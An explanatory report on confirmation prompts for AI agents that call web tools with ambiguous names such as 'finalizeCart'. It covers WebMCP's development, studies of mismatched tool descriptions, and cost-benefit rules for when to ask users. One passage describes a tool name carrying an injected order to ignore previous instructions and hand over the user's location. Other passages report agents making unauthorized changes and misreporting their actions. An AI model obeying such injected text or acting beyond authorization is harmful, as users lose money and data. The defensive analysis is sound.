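# Confirmation prompts for AI agents when a tool does not say whether it completes an action

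## What goes wrong when a tool's name does not say whether it completes an action?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions for a user. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that a website or program offers, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Some tools only prepare an action, such as by drafting an email or putting goods in a cart, while others complete it by sending the email or placing the order. When a tool's name does not make clear which it does, the agent may buy, send or delete something that the user only wanted to look at. One proposed safeguard is a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve a particular tool call before it can run.

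Victor Huang of Microsoft gives an example in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides dated 10 November 2025 for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that is developing a browser interface for agents. A user wants to view their cart on a shopping site, and the site offers a tool named "finalizeCart". The name could mean "review cart contents" or "complete purchase". If the agent assumes the first meaning but the site's developer intended the second, the agent buys the goods by mistake. Huang also assumes that an agent can inherit the user's identity from the browser and may hold payment information. Otherwise, a login page or an empty card form might have stopped the purchase and given the user a chance to notice.

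### One call from registration to response

The agent cannot simply look up what finalizeCart does because of how tools reach it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. WebMCP is a proposal, led by Google and Microsoft, to let web pages offer tools in much the same form. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) explains that a WebMCP tool has the same parts as an MCP tool (a name, description, input schema and function), while the browser handles how messages travel. The main difference here is that a WebMCP tool's function is JavaScript running in the page the user has open, rather than a program on a company's server.

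WebMCP is a community draft, not a W3C standard, but it is already in use. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, invites websites to join a public trial that began with Chrome 149. In August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google told the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, that developers had registered tools about 172 million times in the trial, according to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). A page registers its tools again each time it loads, so the number of distinct tools must be far smaller.

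Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft, a web page must register a tool before an agent can call it. The page gives the browser a name, a description in ordinary language, the function to run and usually an input schema (a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool expects). The browser rejects a name longer than 128 characters, a name that another tool on the page already has, and an empty description. It accepts any other description and never checks whether it matches what the function does.

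In the next step, discovery, the browser gives its built-in agent a snapshot of the page's tools, often with screenshots. The May 2026 version of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* calls this snapshot an observation. The agent does not run the page's code; it learns about finalizeCart from the tool's name, description and input schema. Google Chrome Labs compares this to a contract in which the agent supplies the arguments and the site's code does the rest. A screenshot may help a little, for example if the page has a large "Place order" button, but it does not show what the function will do.

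The agent then compares the user's request with the available tool names, and finalizeCart closely matches a request to see the final cart. If the site also offers a tool with a name like "viewCart", the agent might avoid the mistake. The input schema can also be a clue, since a tool that requires a card number and a delivery address probably buys something. But a shop that has both on file needs neither, so its finalizeCart may take no inputs whether it shows the cart or places the order. Similarly, Google Chrome Labs gives an example call to a tool named "bookSlot" with a date, a time, a name and an email address as arguments. Those arguments would be the same if the function only held the slot until someone confirmed it.

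Once the agent calls the tool, the browser runs the function and the site's code determines what happens. The draft contains a command that lets the developer pause the function partway through to ask the user something, but a developer who sees no need for the question can leave it out.

In the last step, the function returns a result, and only then can the agent find out that it has made a purchase. If the developer chose to return an order number, the agent can tell the user and perhaps try to cancel. A bare "success" could mean either that the order was placed or that the cart is ready, so the agent may report that the cart is ready for review. The agent therefore has to decide what the tool does from its name alone, and any evidence that it was wrong arrives after the money has been spent.

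### Accidental misrepresentation and three other failures

The finalizeCart case is an accidental misrepresentation, meaning that a tool's name or description suggests an effect that differs from its real one, without anyone intending to deceive. The label may be plainly wrong, such as a description that nobody updated after the code changed, or it may be correct on one reading and wrong on another, as finalizeCart is. Ambiguous labels are probably harder for a developer to catch, because someone who already knows that the function places an order will read the name that way and see nothing to fix.

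Even careful documentation contains ambiguous tool names. Chrome for Developers gives "checkout" as a sample tool name, which can mean either the page where a shopper pays or the act of paying. The same page recommends a "submit_application" tool to help agents enter a user's details in the right form fields, though the name suggests that the tool sends the form. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has a similarly named tool, "proceed_to_checkout", but its description makes clear that it takes the shopper to checkout with the current cart. In separate advice on naming, Chrome for Developers (2026) asks developers to distinguish carrying out an action from starting it, so that "create-event" makes the calendar entry and "start-event-creation-process" only starts the process of making one.

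Three other failures can lead to the same unwanted purchase, and they need different treatment.

A site operator could deliberately give the name "viewCart" to a function that places an order, hoping that agents will call it. Advice on clear naming doesn't help against such an operator, but an outside check or a penalty does. In a comment sent to a W3C security mailing list, Jones (2025) feared that an agent might start ordering goods on the user's credit card, and asked for a separate layer of software to test a tool's stated purpose against its results. Such a layer would also catch honest mistakes if it could run before the purchase, but this is hard to arrange for a function that runs inside someone else's shop.

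An attacker may also hide instructions in a tool's name. Huang's slides show a weather tool whose ordinary name is followed by an order to ignore previous instructions and supply the user's location. The danger is that the model may obey this text, whatever the tool itself does. Chrome for Developers (2026), in guidance for people who build agents, recommends classifiers that scan tool descriptions for injected commands before any tool runs. Such a scanner would correctly pass finalizeCart, because the name contains no injected command. The guidance also recommends a "critic", a second language model that compares the planned call with the user's request. This seems more promising for cases where the ambiguity is accidental, but the critic judges the call by the tool's name and arguments, so it relies on the same ambiguous word as the agent and could easily reach the same conclusion.

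Finally, a user's words may be ambiguous even when the tool's name is clear. Chrome for Developers' tutorial *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* gives an example in which a user looks over three flights and says the morning one on Delta "looks good". The agent calls "book_flight" and books it. The remark could have been an instruction to buy or just an opinion about the flight, and relabeling the tool would not settle which. The remedy is to ask what the user meant. One of Shopify's tools does this when a request to change the cart is ambiguous, returning a set of options and leaving the cart unchanged.

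Unlike these, accidental misrepresentation is a problem that everyone involved would like to fix. The developer has no reason to defend a confusing name and may lose a customer over it. Huang suggests that sites should perhaps make their names and descriptions unambiguous and test them with different browser agents, and asks whether they should also do so in different languages. But developers can only fix the misreadings they find, and each new model may interpret an old label differently. Some mistakes will get through, and the only remaining safeguard is to stop the call before it takes effect.

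### How the WebMCP group has treated the problem

A footnote to the finalizeCart case in Huang's slides reads "noted to not really be a security concern". One reason for that view is that security work normally assumes an adversary, whereas here a shop and an agent understand a word differently. Still, the user's loss is the same as if there had been an attacker, and if the security review doesn't cover the problem, no one may be responsible for fixing it.

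The group continued to address the mismatch in its document on security and privacy considerations, which Huang wrote and the group had adopted by W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) of 11 December. Jones quoted the document as saying there is "no guarantee that the WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". This covers both fraud and accident, which an agent cannot tell apart if it has only the label.

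For some time, the WebMCP specification did not include the warning. Its spring 2026 drafts had no text under the heading "Security and privacy considerations". At W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 14 May, Johann Hofmann of Google proposed moving Huang's document into the specification. At W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 11 June, the group approved its updated considerations for review by other W3C bodies. The WebKit team, which develops the engine of Apple's Safari browser, has since quoted the "no guarantee" sentence as part of the specification.

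Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reproduces WebKit's objection that WebMCP cannot deliver the reliability it is meant to provide, because the agent still interprets each tool from an ambiguous name and description that it cannot verify. WebKit would rather improve the markup of ordinary pages, which people and agents share. Supporters of WebMCP can fairly reply that an agent without declared tools must guess what buttons do, over many more steps. Farolino also told the TAG that agents already misuse ordinary web pages without WebMCP. A button labelled "Finalize cart" would be just as ambiguous, but a shopper could see it and hesitate over the wording. As Matthew Atkinson pointed out in the TAG's September 2026 discussion, the user never sees the information that WebMCP gives the agent.

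### The proposed remedy and its first difficulty

A confirmation prompt gives the shopper that opportunity back. If the agent calls finalizeCart and a prompt to confirm the order appears, a user who only wanted to look can decline. This works even if nobody foresaw the misreading, and whether the fault was in the tool's name or the user's request. It does require a person at the screen, but the WebMCP group resolved in September 2025 to focus first on uses with a human in the loop (W3C, 2025).

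Support for some kind of confirmation prompt is broad. In the December 2025 meeting, Hofmann said that agents built to the WebMCP specification should ask for permission before taking an action, and that the specification could require consent. Chrome for Developers says websites can request a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, OpenAI reviews each call to a website's tool before it runs and asks the person to confirm sensitive ones.

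None of these proposals involves a prompt before every call. Searching a catalogue or sorting a list of flights may take several calls, and a user who had to approve each one would do better to use the website directly. The prompt is for consequential actions, which are costly or hard to reverse, such as paying, sending, publishing or deleting. So something must recognise a tool as consequential before the prompt can appear.

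Even people who know exactly what a tool does can find it hard to say whether it completes an action. When the WebMCP group discussed the question in May 2026, Hofmann gave the easy example of email, where drafting is reversible and sending is not. A harder case was a calendar entry that also sends invitations to other people, because it can be deleted, but not before the guests have seen it. Huang worried that developers would apply the word "consequential" too loosely. The group considered several machine-readable labels for tools but chose none, and agreed only to collect use cases. In online retail, the MACH Alliance, an industry body, finds that nobody has published a shared vocabulary for which actions are dangerous, so each site decides for itself.

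The decision whether to ask the user for confirmation may also fall to a party that does not know what finalizeCart does. The site's developer knows and could build a confirmation prompt into the function, but may assume that any call to it means the user has decided to buy. If the site does not ask, the decision often passes to the agent, which still has only the tool's name and description to go on. An agent that takes finalizeCart to mean "review cart contents" will think the call is harmless and see no reason to ask.

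## How often do tool descriptions mislead agents by accident?

Researchers who compared tool descriptions with code in 2026 found a mismatch in roughly one tool in ten. Many more tools have descriptions too thin to show what a call will do. Both findings concern MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents over MCP, rather than web pages that use WebMCP. They measure how often descriptions are faulty, and a faulty description does harm only when an agent acts on it. There is much less evidence on how often agents mistake a tool that completes an action for one that prepares it.

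### Mismatches between description and code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as inconsistent if it does something other than what its description says, or if running it has any effect the description omits. The definition ignores the developer's intent, so it covers fraud as well as accident, though the paper cites ordinary causes such as outdated documentation. The researchers examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python.

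The program collected each tool's description and code, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and gave both to a language model. Because models' answers tend to follow the framing of a question, the program asked once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers differed, a third prompt asked the model to compare the reasons and decide. On a hand-labelled set of 400 tools, the first question alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. The full procedure caught 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the tools it flagged had one.

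It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.9% of the total, and 35% of servers had at least one. A further 11.3% of tools had no description, possibly because some developers do not know that MCP's Python toolkit can build the description from a comment in the code.

The true rate may be somewhat higher. Half of the 400 hand-labelled tools were ones that the program had cleared, and 5 of those 200 were inconsistent. The program cleared about 15,000 tools in all, so at the same rate it would have missed nearly 400. Correcting for both these misses and false alarms would put the rate at about 13% of the tools that have a description, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed tools.

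Most of these mismatches would not cause an unwanted purchase. The most common kind, at 35%, is a description that claims a feature the code lacks, which is more likely to make a task fail. In about a quarter of cases, or just under 3% of tools with a description, the main fault is an undeclared side effect. Some of these are minor, such as leaving intermediate files on a disk. The study probably undercounts ambiguous descriptions, the kind closest to the finalizeCart problem, because the program caught only 26 of 40 test examples, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other kind.

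One of the mismatches involved a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange. According to its description, the tool would get "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submitted the order immediately. The developer may have expected the agent's own software to ask for approval. An agent relying on the description has good reason not to ask the user itself, because the tool is supposed to do so.

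Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar-looking figure from a larger sample in *Don't believe everything you read*. About 13% of 10,240 MCP servers had documentation that covered less than 80% of what the code could do, as did 11 of 72 servers for online retail. But the study compared the code with each server's documentation, such as its README file, not with the descriptions of individual tools. The documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a trading platform, left out its functions for submitting and cancelling orders. The agent might still have learned of them from the tool list. A user who installed the server after reading the documentation is more likely to be surprised.

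Shi and colleagues found that 8% of servers account for 60% of the mismatches they counted, and Li and colleagues found that severe mismatches largely disappear among the most popular servers. Users who keep to popular servers therefore probably face less risk than the averages suggest.

### Checking the code before each call

If descriptions are unreliable, software could examine the tools' code instead. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Brown University. Its example is a tool that writes text to a file, as its description states, but also sends usage statistics elsewhere. That could be a leak for a programmer working on a company's private code, and the agent cannot anticipate it.

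Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyzes its code and lists what it can do to the outside world, such as writing files or contacting the network. The program does not use a language model, so an unclear description cannot mislead it. But the list can lack details, such as which files the tool will write, because the agent supplies the file name only when it makes the call. The tool's developer therefore also wraps each operation on the list in a sandbox, a layer of code that checks the operation against the user's policy just before it happens. The analysis confirms that no operation bypasses the sandbox. When the agent requests a call, software on the user's side compares the list with the policy and either blocks the call or passes it on with limits attached.

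The authors tried a prototype on three programming scenarios, each in a harmless version and a version with an unwanted effect. The prototype allowed all the harmless versions and blocked all the unwanted effects. Code analysis without the sandboxes also blocked every unwanted effect but stopped one harmless task. An ordinary sandbox around the whole server stopped one harmless task and let two unwanted effects through. The test shows the idea can work, but three scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate. Only one scenario involved an inaccurate description, and the authors had added the hidden statistics to that tool themselves.

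The system would help less with finalizeCart because the prototype controls web access by domain. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that reading a social media post and publishing one can happen on the same domain. Showing a cart and paying for it may likewise both be requests to the shop's domain.

### Vague descriptions and the effect of rewriting them

A description can match the code and still be unclear to the agent. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, looked for such defects in 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. ("Smell" is a programmers' term for a sign of poor quality.) Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, including how well it explained the tool's purpose, limitations and inputs. An average below 3 on any point counted as a defect. By this standard, 97% of descriptions had at least one defect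 and 56% had an unclear purpose. Results did not differ significantly between servers run by companies such as PayPal and GitHub and those run by the wider community.

The standard is strict. A tool for searching Airbnb counted as having an unclear purpose because one of the three models gave it a 2, while the others gave it a 3. So the 56% is not the share of tools that an agent would misunderstand. But some of the low-scoring descriptions do leave it unclear whether the tool completes an action. For example, the description of PayPal's "create_invoice" tool, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", does not make clear whether the customer receives the invoice immediately or the seller can still review it.

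The researchers then tested whether better descriptions help. They ran the tools from an existing benchmark to learn the tools' limits, had a language model rewrite the descriptions, and gave agents the benchmark's 231 tasks. The share of tasks completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models. Three of the four needed more steps, with a median increase of 67%, and success fell in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject area.

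For three of the models, the authors took the scores with the original descriptions from an earlier publication instead of rerunning the tasks, so part of the improvement may have other causes. The best model with rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1, completed only 29% of the tasks. Models available in late 2026 are far stronger and may gain less from the extra text, or may make better use of it. More importantly, the higher success rate does not show that agents made fewer mistakes about what a tool would do, because a task in this benchmark can also fail when the agent chooses the wrong tool, supplies a bad input or runs out of steps.

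### Choosing the wrong tool and misjudging the right one

Two other studies look only at how models choose between tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited the descriptions of competing tools and found that some edits drastically increased how often models used a tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that when servers did the same job, models selected the one with descriptions that met the recommended standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. In a separate test that introduced defects one at a time, defects in a description's accuracy and in how it covered the tool's functionality affected selection most.

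The contest shows that wording affects a model's choice, but the servers were equivalent, so no choice was wrong. It also provides little evidence about whether the model understood what would happen next. A model might call a tool more often because its description is well written, yet still misjudge the tool's effect.

An agent can also choose the right tool but be wrong about what it will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an order ready, and the shop offers only one tool for orders. The agent is right to pick it, but may expect it to stop at the checkout page when it actually charges the user's card. This error matters more for the design of confirmation prompts than a poor choice of tool, because an agent that expects a preview has no reason to ask the user for confirmation.

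None of these studies measures how often agents choose the right tool but misjudge what it does. Shi and colleagues give examples of tools that could run an operation the agent did not intend, but they found these by reading code rather than watching agents. A direct test would pair the same description with two versions of a tool, one that opens a checkout page and one that places the order, and ask the model before each call what it expects to happen. Repeating the test with different wordings would show which ones mislead and how often. A more capable model would not necessarily be better at telling the versions apart, because both have the same description. At most, it could recognize that the description does not say whether the tool places the order.

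### The order-prints tool

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's explainer for its WebMCP proposal contains an accidentally misleading tool description. In one scenario, a user named Jen designs a yard sale flyer on a fictional website with help from her browser's agent. The site offers a tool named "order-prints", described as "Orders the current design for printing and shipping to the user." Jen asks for ten copies and the agent calls the tool. The browser then opens a checkout page, where Jen can complete the order with one click.

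The description suggests that the tool completes an order, but in the scenario it only prepares one. The tool runs a function called "initiatePrintCheckout", which also suggests that it only prepares the order, but the agent does not see the code. The inputs do not help either, because they are only a number of copies and a page size.

This misreading is the opposite of the one with finalizeCart, and it does less harm. An agent that takes the description literally might ask Jen to confirm a purchase that she will have to confirm again on the checkout page. If she only wanted to see the price, the agent might avoid the tool. It might also tell her that the prints are on their way when the order is still unpaid. The sample function returns no result that would reveal the mistake, so the agent would have to look at the page to discover it.

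The danger is greater if another developer copies the description for a site that charges a saved card as soon as the tool runs. The description would be accurate there, and it would not look wrong on either developer's site. But an agent that had come to expect a checkout page from tools that "order" things would spend the user's money without warning.

### WebKit's objection and the case for declared tools

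The WebKit team gives this ambiguity as one reason for opposing WebMCP. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, attributes the team's comment to Mike Wyrzykowski and dates it to the week before 15 June 2026. Wyrzykowski also argued that an agent is in effect assistive technology, like a screen reader, and should operate a site as its user would. Better page markup would also help people who use screen readers or keyboards, whereas a separate set of tools gives agents clearer information than those users get.

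WebMCP's supporters reply that it is worse in practice to have agents simulate a user's clicks and typing, which the explainer calls "brittle". A participant in the W3C TAG discussion gave the example of an agent writing an email on a web page. The agent may put the subject line in the body because it does not understand the form, whereas a tool can have separate inputs for the subject and the body.

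In a comment to the TAG on 6 August 2026, Farolino (2026) wrote that Microsoft and Google had both found that WebMCP gave users a far better experience than having agents operate the page. He also cited independent developers' tests in which WebMCP made agents more accurate, three to eight times cheaper to run and four to five times faster. He pointed out that Apple, whose engineers develop WebKit, lets its own assistant control Mac apps only through declared actions much like WebMCP's tools, even though those apps are known for good accessibility. He asked the TAG for evidence that better markup could match these results.

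That is a strong case for declared tools on speed, cost and the handling of inputs, and WebKit's comment, as quoted, contains no measurements against it. But an agent can fill in every field correctly and still place an order that the user only wanted to review. Farolino's comment has no figures on that kind of mistake, so an improvement in overall accuracy does not resolve WebKit's concern about ambiguous descriptions.

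Ordinary buttons may have an advantage over tools in this one respect. An agent that clicks through a shop usually sees a checkout page, with a total and an order button, before it can buy anything. A tool can carry out all these steps in a single call, so the agent never sees the page that might have corrected its mistake.

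## When is a confirmation prompt worth the interruption?

A confirmation prompt pauses a tool call so the user can check its intended effect, such as an $80 charge to a saved card. The user can approve the call, change something first, such as the quantity, or cancel it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an early agent that operated a web browser, gives two examples. In one, the agent asks before sending an email it has drafted. In the other, it has selected all the emails under a label and asks before deleting them.

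A prompt helps only if the agent shows it, it accurately describes what the call will do, and the user reads it. An agent that has misunderstood what a tool does may never show one, and people pay less attention to prompts they see often. Even a prompt that works takes up the user's time, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the interruption.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that a call completes something the user did not want, and L the loss if it does. Let d be the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, and c the loss from the interruption, in the same units as L.

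Without a prompt, the expected loss per call is p × L. With one, only the mistakes that the user misses get through, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but every call now costs c. The prompt therefore prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and it is worth showing when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%, L is $80, d is 0.9 and c is $0.30. The prompt cuts the expected loss per call from $1.60 to $0.16, at a cost of $0.30. Over 1,000 calls, the user would avoid 18 of 20 unwanted orders, saving $1,440 for $300 worth of interruptions. The prompt saves more than it costs only when p is above c ÷ (d × L), which is about 0.42% here.

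The break-even point moves a long way with the size of the loss. These examples keep d at 0.9 and c at $0.30:

| Unwanted action | L | Expected saving per prompt if p is 2% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order that is easy to cancel | $5 | $0.09 | 6.7% |
| An order the user cannot return | $80 | $1.44 | 0.42% |
| A nonrefundable flight | $2,000 | $36 | 0.017% |

L is the loss that remains after the user has undone whatever they can. For an order that is easy to cancel, this may be only a few minutes' trouble if the user notices in time. For the flight, a prompt is worth the interruption even if the agent makes a mistake only once in 6,000 calls. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same point without the arithmetic: a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it is reversible, but unacceptable if it is not. Some losses, such as the only copy of a family's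 photographs, have no obvious price, but the exact figure hardly matters when L is very large, because almost any realistic p justifies asking.

There is also a reason to ask for confirmation below the break-even point. At p = 0.3%, an agent following the rule would place $80 orders without asking, because 1,000 prompts would cost $300 and prevent only $216 of losses. The user would get fewer interruptions but about three unauthorized charges, a tradeoff they might never have agreed to. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a similar cost-benefit calculation but argues that a large enough benefit cannot make up for a lack of authorization. On that view, a user can reasonably insist on approving every payment, whatever the value of p. OpenAI's policy for Operator also set rules by type of action, requiring safeguards such as confirmation for purchases and emails and prohibiting stock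 trades.

### Putting real numbers into the rule

The 2% in the example is an assumption, but a plausible one. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected uses, it found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With only five cases, the true rate of such errors for that early model could reasonably have been anywhere from about 2% to 11% of tasks. The rate per call would be lower, since a task can involve many calls. None of the five was clearly a case of the agent completing an action it meant only to prepare.

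*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports higher rates on tasks designed to cause mistakes. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and a program compared the changes they made with those the user had authorized. Agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the other tasks. One ambiguous request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases. The ambiguity was in the request or the data rather than in the tools, so these figures do not give a value of p for finalizeCart, but they do suggest that p varies greatly from one call to another.

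Averaging p over all calls can make prompts look more expensive than they need to be. Suppose that p is 40% for one call in 20, because the tool's name is ambiguous, and zero for the rest. The average is still 2%. Prompting before every call costs $0.30 per call, while prompting before only the ambiguous ones prevents the same losses for an average of $0.015 per call. But this requires a way to tell which calls are ambiguous.

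Researchers have estimated c by asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) found that users were comfortable giving such figures in dollars. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) described a program that used computer activity, calendar entries and nearby conversation to estimate whether a user was busy. One user put the cost of an interruption at $1 when busy and nothing when free. If the program estimated a 30% chance that this user was busy, the expected cost would be $0.30, as in the example above. These studies concerned alerts such as incoming messages. A confirmation prompt may cost less if the user is already watching the agent, or more if the user has left and the task has to wait.

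OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This resembles the d of 0.9 in the example, but it does not measure d alone, because the reduction also depends on how often the prompt appeared. d does not need to be very high when the other numbers are favorable. With p at 2% and L at $80, the prompt is still worth its cost if users catch only one mistake in five.

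### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule is a simple case of an analysis that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that examined each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking and filled in an appointment where it could.

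Horvitz gave each of these options one value if the user wanted the action and another if not, then weighted the two values by their probabilities. Asking is typically a little worse than acting when the user wants the action, and much better when the user doesn't. As the program becomes more confident that the user wants the action, the best choice therefore changes at two thresholds, first from doing nothing to asking, and then from asking to acting.

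The shopping example needs one more number to include the option of doing nothing, which here means leaving the step to the user. Suppose that a wanted call saves the user $2 worth of effort. The expected costs are then:

| Option | Expected cost | At p = 2% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the call | p × $80 | $1.60 | $40.00 |
| Ask first | $0.30 + p × $8 | $0.46 | $4.30 |
| Leave it to the user | (1 − p) × $2 | $1.96 | $1.00 |

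Asking is the best option when p is between about 0.42% and 17%. Above 17%, the agent should not request the call at all, because users miss one mistake in ten and mistakes are now common. If users caught every mistake, asking would remain the best option up to 85%. When a name like finalizeCart is equally likely to mean either thing, p is 50%, so it may be better to let the user open the cart or to find a clearer tool than to rely on a prompt.

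A system does not have to calculate all this before every call. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, and LookOut let its users do so. The thresholds can also change with the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher then.

Horvitz's analysis covers a single decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended it by weighing the time a user spends on checks against the time needed to find an error and redo the steps after it. In an experiment with 48 participants and simulated agents, checks at the points this method chose cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The method assumes that the agent can redo a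 faulty step, which is not true of a nonrefundable order. The user has to check before such a step, even if the most efficient schedule would put the check later.

In an earlier study with eight participants, Zhou and colleagues also found that agents often listed one action and carried out another. One agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4 as a start date, while the screen showed July 9. If a confirmation prompt had repeated the list, the user would have seen July 4, the correct date, and unknowingly approved July 9.

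### The system's estimate of its own uncertainty

Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* (2021) gives designers similar advice. For example, when an assistant is unsure whom to call, asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. A related Microsoft design pattern, *Disambiguate before acting*, recommends setting a level of uncertainty at which the system asks the user a question or offers a list of options. It suggests that designers consider not interrupting when the system is sufficiently confident, and consider suppressing the feature when confidence is extremely low. Suppressing the feature corresponds to Horvitz's option of doing nothing.

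Microsoft recommends the pattern for systems that can compute their own uncertainty and list the likely alternatives. Horvitz's method has the same requirement, because it compares a probability with thresholds. LookOut got its probability from a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what the user did. An agent that encounters finalizeCart for the first time has no earlier calls to learn from. If it misreads the name without noticing the ambiguity, its estimate of p will be close to zero and it won't ask under either method.

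The estimate also has to be precise. To apply the rule to an $80 order, the agent must distinguish a 0.1% chance of a mistake from a 1% chance, and the relevant probabilities for the $2,000 flight are even smaller. When language models estimated probabilities of this general kind in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), their confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well in an animal-guessing game but less well in medical diagnosis. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with near-identical ones where it should stop. The best of 17 models got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs.

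Even so, a rough probability can be useful if the agent combines it with the stakes. Dong and colleagues had their agent ask a question only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighed the burden of asking. In 18 of 20 test conditions, this did at least as well as the best of the hand-tuned alternatives, which included asking whenever confidence fell below a fixed level. A fixed level works poorly across tasks because it does not account for L. Being 98% sure may be enough for the order that is easy to cancel, but not for the flight. However, these experiments were about users' preferences and medical conditions, and did not test whether a model can recognize that a tool's description is ambiguous.

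### Confirming an action or clarifying a request

The question about Bill G. and Bill C. is a clarifying question, asked to find out what the user wants. A confirmation prompt comes only when a particular call is ready to run.

Clarifying questions are often most useful early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. On one benchmark, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks, compared with 44% if they learned it halfway through and 40% if they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, the benefit had gone. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, could generally wait until about halfway. A confirmation prompt, by contrast, can come at the end of a long task and still prevent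 the whole loss, as long as it comes before the purchase.

When the user's request is ambiguous, a clarifying question is usually better than a confirmation prompt. If Alice sent two emails called "Q3 Plan", the agent can ask which one to forward. A confirmation prompt would show only the one the agent had chosen, and a user who had forgotten the other might approve the wrong email. Confirmation can also fail when the agent takes steps in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues describe agents that, when told to cancel a flight and rebook, cancelled it before checking whether another was available. A user who had asked for the cancellation would probably approve it, unless the prompt also showed that the agent had not yet found a replacement.

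When a tool is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify their request tends not to help. If a user asks to see the cart and the agent replies, "Do you want to view your cart or buy the items?", the user will answer "view", and the agent will call finalizeCart, believing that it only displays the cart. The user can't explain what the tool does either, since they have probably never seen its name. An agent that notices the ambiguity can look for evidence on the page without interrupting the user. If it finds none, it should instead ask for confirmation immediately before the call and say that the call may buy the items. A prompt that says only "Show your cart?" would repeat the agent's mistake, and the user would have every reason to approve it.

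## Can the agent be trusted to decide when to ask?

A developer can let the agent decide when to ask the user for confirmation. This kind of prompt, called an agent-triggered prompt, appears only if the agent judges the action to be consequential. It works well when the agent knows what it is about to do. An agent that knows it is ordering shoes can ask first, and the user may notice that they are the wrong size. But an agent that takes finalizeCart to mean "review cart contents" does not think there is an order to ask about. The same misreading causes the purchase and prevents the prompt, so users are least likely to be asked in the cases where they most need a prompt.

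### The decision rule when the prompt may not appear

The earlier calculation assumed that the prompt always appears. Let g be the chance that it appears when a call would complete something the user did not want. The user stops the mistake only if the prompt appears and the user then catches the problem, which has a probability of g × d. The expected loss that remains is therefore

p × L × (1 − g × d).

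With p at 2%, L at $80 and d at 0.9, the expected loss is $1.60 per call without a prompt and $0.16 with one that always appears. If g is only 0.2, the loss is still $1.31. Over 1,000 calls, the agent would ask about roughly 4 of the 20 unwanted orders, and about 16 would go through without a prompt. Even if users caught every unwanted order the agent asked about, the loss would be $1.28 per call.

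A low g is hard for users to notice, because the agent may still prompt often and seem very cautious. Suppose the agent asks before all 980 orders the user wants, but before only 4 of the 20 the user doesn't want. At $0.30 each, these 984 prompts cost $295 and prevent $288 of losses, so the user would be slightly better off with no prompts.

g also varies with the kind of mistake. An agent that emails the wrong person still knows that it is sending an email, so it can follow an instruction to ask first. OpenAI's finding that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90% suggests that g was high for the mistakes in that test. If the 90% corresponds to g × d, then g was at least 0.9, since d cannot be more than 1. But none of the irreversible errors in the test was clearly a case of Operator completing something it meant only to prepare. The figure therefore says little about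 finalizeCart, for which g could be close to zero.

### What developers tell their models

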